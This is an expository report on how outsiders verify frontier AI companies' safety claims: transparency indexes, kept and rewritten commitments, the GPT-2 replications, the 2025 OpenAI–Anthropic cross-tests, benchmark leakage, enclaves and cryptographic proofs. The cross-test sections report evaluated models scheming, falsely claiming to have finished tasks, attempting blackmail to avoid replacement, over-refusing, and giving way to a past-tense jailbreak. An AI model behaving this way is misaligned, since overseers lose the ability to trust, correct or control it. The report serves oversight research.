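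The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to a study of how companies respond to information requests, because its team asks companies for information and scores what they disclose. For the latest edition, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta each submitted a report on their flagship model (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The team had to compile the other six reports itself, including those on Anthropic and xAI.

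The 23 companies contacted produced seven reports, a response rate of 30%, or 54% if only the 13 scored companies are counted. The 30% figure is fairer if all 23 received the same request. Neither rate can be used to predict how often a company would let a reviewer examine a model, since a transparency report is much easier to provide and the company chooses what goes into it.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The team had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't only reflect changes in companies' behaviour. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used in training, which it had published a year earlier. Companies also often described their evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce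 them, which is a more serious problem for anyone checking safety claims. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

A panel of experts gave some companies better marks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026). On information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. Anthropic placed only in the middle of the transparency index, where it submitted no report. The content of that index may partly explain the difference, since about a third of it concerns the data, labour and computing that go into a model, and a company can be secretive about those while publishing a lot about safety tests. The institute also asks companies to fill in a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the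 eight companies did so in the previous round.

### Commitments kept, missed and rewritten

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave), the security of model weights, and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

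The study by Wang and colleagues is better read as a measure of how much an outsider could confirm, which was about half, than as evidence that the companies broke 47% of their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation from the company. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. The White House also set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

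Promises to publish a document are easy to check. Twelve companies published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but Stelling and colleagues list six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a short report on a model's abilities and risks), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

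Companies also rewrite commitments. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of what it publishes. xAI also removed the draft's specific limits on dangerous abilities, a month after releasing Grok 4, whose cyber test results exceeded the draft's limits. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversee its framework, then replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

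Companies have also changed larger commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the safety index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Anthropic did explain publicly and at length why it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. A count of broken promises would miss these changes, because a company that withdraws a promise before it falls due hasn't broken it. To catch them, anyone keeping such a count needs dated copies of every version of each commitment.

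A company may also provide less than it promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, but researchers told NPR that the pilot announced in November fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### What companies do with outside findings

Gaining access and publishing a finding does not ensure that the company acts on it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The reports came from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might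 pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company said publicly that it was responding to the finding. The team documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

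The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A company may fix a flaw without crediting whoever found it, or fix it in the next model, and it may not want to publicize a weakness that attackers could still exploit elsewhere. But the study does show how rarely an outsider can confirm a repair. If an evaluator reports that a safeguard fails and the company later describes its safeguards as robust without saying what it changed, the evaluator has to repeat the test to check the claim, and may no longer have the access to do so.

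### How to run a request study

A study of access requests to AI companies could borrow most of its method from the studies of research data. Researchers could write to all of the perhaps 20 companies that have signed safety commitments or build models near the frontier, but an average across so few would mean little. If seven of 20 companies granted a request, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. It would be more useful to publish each company's answer next to the promise it relates to.

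Every company would receive the same requests, running from cheap to costly:

- the date of the last outside review of its compliance with its own framework, and the reviewer's name;
- the standard terms it offers outside evaluators, including who may publish;
- the questions, settings and scoring rules behind one result in its latest system card;
- the full text of an outside assessment that it has published only in part;
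- four weeks' use of the model version behind a published safety score, with the filters off.

A company could have sound security reasons for refusing the last of these, but it would struggle to justify refusing the first on those grounds, because it could answer in one email without revealing anything an attacker could use.

The requests should come from real teams that would use what they receive, because an AI company would check a stranger's credentials before giving access to a model, and an invented team could not accept that access. A well-known evaluator and a competent but obscure university group could each send the same requests to every company, some weeks apart and in random order, to test whether reputation affects the response.

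Before sending any requests, the researchers would register the wording, the deadlines and the number of reminders. Two reminders and 60 days, as in the study of *Nature* and *Science* papers, seem reasonable for documents, with a longer deadline for access to a model. They would record silence, refusal with or without a reason, a promise, partial delivery and full delivery as separate outcomes. They would count a promise as delivery only once someone had received the material and managed to use it. For access to models, they could use the categories in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, which cover the level of access (from the ordinary filtered interface to directly reading and changing a model's weights), its length (from under a week to over five weeks) and freedom to publish (from complete freedom to findings that stay inside the company).

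Requesters could sign agreements to keep material confidential, but not agreements that barred them from reporting whether they had received it. Such a ban could keep the worst outcomes out of the results. If a company insisted on one, the researchers would end the request and report why.

Companies would probably notice the study, because the field is small and many people in it know each other. They might then treat requests better than usual, so the results would be an upper limit on what an ordinary requester could expect. Publicity seems to have some effect. In 2024, when companies were first asked to submit reports for the transparency index, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators.

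Recruiting the well-known evaluators may be harder, because they would risk their existing access by documenting refusals. The researchers could instead ask them, in confidence, for a list of the requests they made over the past two years and the outcome of each. This would rely on the evaluators' own records, but it would also cover requests that companies answered before they knew anyone was tracking them.

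## Replication by outsiders: GPT-2 in 2019 and the OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests of 2025

Outsiders who get no evidence from a company can sometimes produce their own by rebuilding the withheld model or testing the version on sale. Several groups rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

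GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. Outsiders could judge the full model only by the scores OpenAI reported and by samples its staff had hand-picked, and OpenAI said it took a few tries to get a good sample.

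OpenAI also said that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It then released larger versions over nine months.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
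| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those figures.)

The sample texts published in May were useful but allowed only a partial check. With about 250,000 for each model and setting, anyone could study how the withheld model wrote. But outsiders could not choose the prompts or fine-tune the model, as someone planning to misuse it would.

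From May, OpenAI also gave the two largest versions to selected research partners. When it released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it reported having four partners. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuning made the model's text harder to detect.

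These partners had the actual model and ran tests that could have shown OpenAI's worries to be exaggerated. Their independence is harder to judge, because OpenAI chose them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, partly because auditors might otherwise seem to risk losing it if they share unflattering results. The Cornell researchers published their finding in *Foreign Affairs* that generated articles were almost as credible as real ones, but this supported OpenAI's case for caution. It doesn't show what would have happened to a partner who concluded that the worries were unfounded.

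### How outsiders rebuilt it

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size version. Some groups building similar models, including the company Hugging Face, had adopted staged release themselves. Connor Leahy, whose *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes his struggles with Google's chips and documentation, also decided against publishing his model. A private replication may satisfy whoever made it, but it doesn't help anyone else check a claim.

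Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their replication of GPT-2 later that month. Neither had worked on language models before. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the students started from the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They then had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had said it collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so the students gathered such links from a public archive of Reddit. They removed Wikipedia pages, text in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents.

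OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its data, so the replicators could not tell whether their filters matched. They tried several times to contact the GPT-2 team about this and about how OpenAI had evaluated the model, without success. They estimated the computing would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google provided it for this and related projects.

The students reported that their rebuilt model had similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most datasets. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's reported results were real and that others could achieve them. It is weaker evidence about how persuasive GPT-2's writing was, since two models can predict text equally well and still differ in what they write. The students' sample, an essay against recycling, is fluent but soon starts recommending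 recycling.

Rebuilding the model also tested OpenAI's argument for withholding it. The delay gained only about six months before someone published a comparable model. By then Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters.

### What the full release let people test

Once OpenAI released the full model in November, anyone could repeat the partners' tests on the same weights. The partners' results mostly confirmed what OpenAI had said about the model's abilities. In Cornell's surveys, readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small gap between the top two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. (In Cornell's earlier comparison, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found real *New York Times* articles credible, but a person had picked out some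 of the better samples, as a propagandist would.)

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for practical use.

Outsiders could not determine from the weights how much harm people would do with the model. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This was weak evidence that the February warning had been wrong, because OpenAI had until then released only the smaller versions. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned whether the fanfare around the release was warranted.

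The release of GPT-2 still lets outsiders run new checks on the model. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a combination of 22 tests, which researchers put together years after GPT-2 came out, to compare GPT-2 with a model he had trained. Nobody could have run that comparison if OpenAI had offered GPT-2 only through an interface and later shut that interface down.

### Why rebuilding is now much harder

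Karpathy's model beat GPT-2's score after about three hours of training that cost roughly $73, according to his account in Willison (2026). Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost of matching it fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

The cost of training the strongest models, by contrast, has risen. Companies seldom publish what a current frontier model costs, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That is more than 2,000 times the Brown students' estimate, and a frontier model in 2026 almost certainly costs more. If the cost of matching GPT-4 also fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, a team with $50,000 would have to wait about eight years to rebuild it. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model many times.

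To replicate a model, outsiders need technical details as well as money. In 2019 OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's size, training objective and data source. It also published the tool that splits text into units for the model, which the Brown students reused. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it didn't even disclose the number of parameters.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned an ability that came from predicting a great deal of text, so another model trained the same way was a fair substitute. Many safety claims now concern tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users. These tendencies depend heavily on later stages of training, where companies use private data and methods to shape the model's behaviour. A rebuilt model could match the original's abilities and still behave quite differently.

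### The cross-tests of 2025

Testing a model that is already on sale avoids most of these costs. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Its o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. It left out o3-pro because, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by VentureBeat, that model did not work with the interface Anthropic's tools best supported.

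Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the model, such as filters, because these would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) describes tests in four areas:

- Instruction hierarchy, or whether a model keeps to a developer's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. In one test, users tried to extract a password, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when users' requests conflicted with the developer's instructions.
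- Jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.
- Hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions and so made few false statements. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more errors.
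- Scheming, which covers lying, deliberate underperformance and cheating on a task. OpenAI ran each of 13 invented situations 100 times. In one, a model gets an impossible programming task and may falsely report that it has finished. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

Anthropic's tests relied more on long simulated conversations. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an automated investigator audited each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. All the models sometimes showed sycophancy, flattering or agreeing with users when they shouldn't,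 and in some cases they endorsed a user's delusions. Neither company's models looked severely misaligned.

The results deserve some trust because each company published findings that favoured its competitor. Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were the best at resolving conflicting instructions. OpenAI's testers had originally written the prompts for that test to break OpenAI's own models, which may have given Claude an advantage because nobody had searched for Claude's particular weaknesses.

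OpenAI's o4-mini was among the most robust models in the company's own jailbreak tests but among the most compliant in Anthropic's misuse tests. A likely explanation is that OpenAI mostly disguised its forbidden requests, while Anthropic's simulated users often asked outright, sometimes with very permissive developer instructions.

The reports also differed on which models refuse too much. Claude looked overcautious on OpenAI's factual questions. In Anthropic's tests, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% in extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Both results can be true, since declining to guess someone's date of birth is different from declining a harmless task, but someone who read only one report would get a one-sided impression.

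Scoring was another problem. OpenAI's staff read the jailbreak results and concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one case, a jailbreak prompt asked how a landlord could turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused bluntly, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants by lawful criteria. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score conversations. It also used set-ups that did not follow OpenAI's interface recommendations, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

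### How good a check the cross-tests were

The cross-tests did well on two of the four conditions. Each company had access to the other's models, and the tests could produce unfavourable results, since they exposed faults in every model. The identity condition held only in part, because the tests were informative about the models on sale but not about the protection customers get when all the filters are on. The results were also soon out of date. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time they appeared, and it said in the post reporting them that GPT-5 was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. The cross-tests could not check that claim, and they did not cover models that either company used only in-house.

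Freedom to publish is harder to assess. Each company released unflattering results about the other, but they had planned the exercise together, so this does not show that either could have published over the other's objection. Access was also fragile. Briefly reported that the companies used special access with relaxed filters, and that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Competitors have the expertise and computing power to test each other well, but disputes over other matters can end their access.

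Since then, companies have published one-sided tests that include their rivals' models. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini sometimes withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in simulations designed to bring out harmful behaviour. Government testers also compare companies' models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research. One-sided tests need less cooperation and can cover more companies. But the rival being tested has no particular reason to relax its filters, so a good result may come from the filters rather than the model.

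### Testing a different model instead

Outsiders who cannot test a withheld model at all can test a substitute and argue from the result. Open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are convenient for this.

Testing a substitute for a withheld model is a better check on general claims than on claims about that model alone. Suppose a company says that a training method prevents deception. If outsiders apply the method to an open-weight model and the model still deceives people, the result seriously undermines the claim. If the company says only that its own withheld model does not deceive people, the same result gives a reason to doubt the claim but cannot refute it. A reassuring result on a substitute is even weaker evidence, because the withheld model may be more capable or have been trained differently.

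Anthropic's finding about blackmail held up on other models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 would resort to blackmail in a fictional office to avoid being replaced. The cross-tests later that year found that every model tested, including OpenAI's four, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. This made it unlikely that the behaviour was specific to one company's training.

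If six comparable models all show a behaviour, a rough estimate of the chance that a withheld seventh shows it too is (6 + 1) / (6 + 2), or about 88%. This assumes that the seventh is drawn from the same pool and that every underlying rate was equally likely beforehand. The estimate is probably too high for a real withheld model, because the six models come from two companies that use similar methods and so are not independent evidence. The seventh model's developer may also have trained it specifically against blackmail scenarios once the results were public.

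The idea that reasoning makes models safer did not transfer as well from OpenAI's models to Claude. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not use reasoning. Someone using those models as substitutes for Claude would have expected Claude to be safer with reasoning switched on. But in a test where users tried to make a maths tutor give away answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. Opus 4 also schemed more with reasoning than without it. The Opus 4 comparison is better evidence of reasoning's effect because it switches reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas OpenAI's reasoning and non-reasoning models differ in other ways too.

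Substitutes are probably most useful for finding attacks to try on the real model. One simple jailbreak rewrites a harmful request as a question about the past, so that "how do people do this?" becomes "how did people do this?" It consistently worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and was the attack to which the two Claude models were most vulnerable, but o3 was much more resistant. Someone who had discovered it on GPT-4o would have had good reason to try it on the other models, but would still have needed access to each one to find out whether it worked.

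## Escrowed evaluation: sealed questions, sealed models and proofs of what was run

Testing the real model instead of a substitute puts both sides' secrets at risk. When an evaluator sends questions through a company's interface, the company's servers receive them as plain text. The questions may then end up in the training data for the company's next model and inflate that model's score. If the company hands over its weights instead, a careless evaluator could lose them, or someone could steal them from the evaluator's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary systems needs to protect both parties' secrets.

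Evaluators have good reason to fear that their questions will leak. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models examined. Companies often promise not to record evaluators' prompts, but evaluators have to take that on trust. Some questions, such as a government's questions about cyberattacks, are too sensitive to send at all. Trask and colleagues know of no company that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

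Some evaluators avoid both leaks by working on the company's premises. Escrowed evaluation aims to prevent them with protected hardware or cryptography instead.

### What happened with OpenAI's o3

The best-known dispute over a secret test concerned OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. The dispute was about ability rather than safety. Although most of the questions were kept off the public internet and outside testers were involved, the headline scores gave a poor idea of the model that OpenAI went on to sell.

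In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The same month, the non-profit ARC Prize published o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but were then hard for AI. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI and ARC Prize each tested the released model.

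| Benchmark | December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | over 25% (OpenAI's own test) | about 10% (Epoch AI's test) |
| ARC-AGI-1, less computing | 75.7% (ARC Prize's test) | 41% (ARC Prize's test, "low" setting) |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing | 87.5% (ARC Prize's test) | 53% (ARC Prize's test, "medium" setting) |

The FrontierMath gap is partly due to people remembering OpenAI's higher figure, 25%. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI got the 25% by letting the model use much more computing time. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used better supporting software, or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 between the two tests.

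The ARC-AGI scores are more striking because the same outside organisation ran both tests, on a private set of 100 puzzles. In December it used two settings that OpenAI had chosen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper setting, at about $26 a puzzle, and 1,024 attempts in the other, at about $4,560 a puzzle.

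OpenAI later confirmed that the model on sale was different from the December one. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and products, added the ability to read images, and did not offer the December level of computing. OpenAI had also trained the December model on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but said it had not directly trained the released one on them. At the medium setting, the released o3 failed to return an answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked those as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60%. At the high setting, it answered only 37 puzzles, too few for the result to count.

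The December ARC-AGI test met three of the four conditions: an outsider had access to the model, the model could have failed, and the tester published the result. It did not meet the fourth, because a customer in April was using a different model from the one tested. Keeping the questions secret could not have prevented that.

### Who could see the questions

FrontierMath's questions were kept from the public, but OpenAI could read them and nearly all the solutions. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and owned its 300 commissioned problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. Epoch could publish any model's score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It got that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI's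 promise not to train on the material was only verbal, according to an Epoch statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a company has trained on the solutions it can see, its model should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch was still finalising this set after the o3 announcement, so nobody could use it to check the December score.

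Later models' scores on held-out problems have also been compared with their scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the benchmark's main tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the held-out problems. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems, and the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference is statistically significant.

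This is mildly reassuring, but the check can detect only large gaps. With only 53 held-out problems in the main tiers, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance, so a company could gain ten points from leaked solutions and still pass.

Neither benchmark can measure much more progress. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a much later version of the puzzles, though only in a particular set-up. Fortune also found that OpenAI's figures had changed shortly before and after publication. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the live announcement later gave 99.99%. A score listed in the announcement for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that it always verifies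 results before publication and that changes between draft and final version are normal. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the changes after publication, which readers could not have noticed without a saved copy.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets someone fix a piece of information now and reveal it later, so that others can detect any change made in between. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

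Suppose an evaluator wants to prove that it settled the answer to a question, 42, before the test. On Monday it publishes the full SHA-256 hash of "42", which begins 73475cb4. It runs the test on Tuesday and reveals the answer on Wednesday. Anyone can then hash "42" and see that it matches the published hash. If the evaluator had changed the answer to "2" to suit the model's output, the hash would begin d4735e3a and would not match.

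But the company could still work out the answer on Monday by hashing every number from 0 to 1,000, which takes a fraction of a second, and finding the hash that begins 73475cb4. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long random string to the answer before hashing, and keeps the string secret until it reveals both. The company would then have to guess the random string too, which is infeasible.

The same method works for a whole test, including the questions, scoring rules and pass mark, and it costs almost nothing. Security researchers use it for software flaws that they cannot yet disclose. A company could also commit to its test results on the day it gets them, which would expose any later change to the figures.

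Commitments have two weaknesses for checking withheld models. Someone can publish five commitments and open only the most favorable one, so it helps to announce the number in advance. More importantly, outsiders can check a commitment only if the file is released. OpenAI could have published a hash of o3's weights in December 2024, but outsiders would have needed the weights to recompute it. If the file stays secret, trusted hardware or a mathematical proof is needed to connect a score to it.

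### Secure enclaves

The hardware solution is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory with keys that no software can read. The data centre's operator can switch the enclave off but should not be able to look inside. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly what software the enclave is running.

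Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to run a safety test this way:

1. The evaluator settles the test code and questions with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts up from published software and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip hashes the software and signs that hash together with the public key.
3. The company and the evaluator each compare the signed hash with the one they expect. If it matches, the company encrypts its model with the enclave's key, and the evaluator does the same with its test.
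4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.

A reader of the log never sees the weights or the questions, but knows that a model with this hash got this score on a test with that hash. Schnabl and colleagues add a stage for customers. If the company also serves its model from an enclave, each answer can come with an attestation that the model that produced it has the same hash as the one in the log. With such attestations, o3's customers would have known straight away that they were not using the December model.

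Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, in its 8-billion-parameter version. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models, and little memory, so they had to store each weight with less precision. This lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. It produced fewer than two tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their own prices put the enclave at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU at $0.12, which is about 48 times. (The 21.7 figure fits an ordinary processor without an enclave.)

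Enclaves that include GPUs have since removed most of this slowdown. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's B200 chips on the same machine with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by a low single-digit percentage when they configured everything correctly.

The largest model publicly reported to have been evaluated in an enclave is GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran it across eight GPUs on a platform from the company Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results on Tinfoil's behalf, so this is a vendor's account. Ordinary use of the model was 6.7% slower inside the enclave. When Pour Demain attached tools that copy out the model's activations, the enclave slowed it by 33%. These tools make the main processor send the GPU its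 instructions one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt all that traffic. In a more detailed breakdown, running the model with the tools took about 3.5 times as long even without an enclave. An evaluator with a few weeks could tolerate either delay.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Ordinary processor | 2.2 times the price of the same processor without an enclave; 48 times that of a GPU |
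| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, 744 billion parameters | Eight H200 GPUs | 6.7% slower in ordinary use; 33% slower when reading activations |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models generally | B200 GPUs | Low single-digit percentage |

Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave test, but security may be. Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers makes a false score less likely, because all of them would have to be compromised in the same way. However, it also makes a leak more likely, because one broken chip is enough to expose the model and the questions.

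The software around the chip can fail too. Meta uses enclaves so that its AI can summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. The security company Trail of Bits audited that system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta had far more money and engineers for its system than most evaluators will have, which suggests that a new evaluation enclave needs its own security audit before anyone puts a frontier model in it.

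### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a trusted chip. It lets a company prove that a score came from a particular secret model without revealing anything else about the model.

The company publishes a commitment to its weights. It then writes out everything the model does to answer a question as a long list of equations, one for each addition or multiplication. It runs the model on the test and uses the intermediate results to construct a short proof that every equation holds for weights that match the commitment. Anyone can check the proof in much less time than it took to make.

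A short proof can show that billions of equations hold. Many systems do this by encoding the equations in polynomials, expressions such as x³ + 2x + 5. Two particular polynomials are identical if every equation holds and different if any fails. Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than the highest power of x in them, so the checker compares the two at a random point. If the highest power is a billion and there are about 10⁷⁶ points to pick from, a false claim would pass with a probability of about 10⁹ / 10⁷⁶, or 10⁻⁶⁷. Further cryptography keeps the model's weights hidden during this comparison.

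South and colleagues proposed this method for model evaluations in 2024 and tried it on small models. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave, and no one has reported using it to evaluate a model near the frontier.

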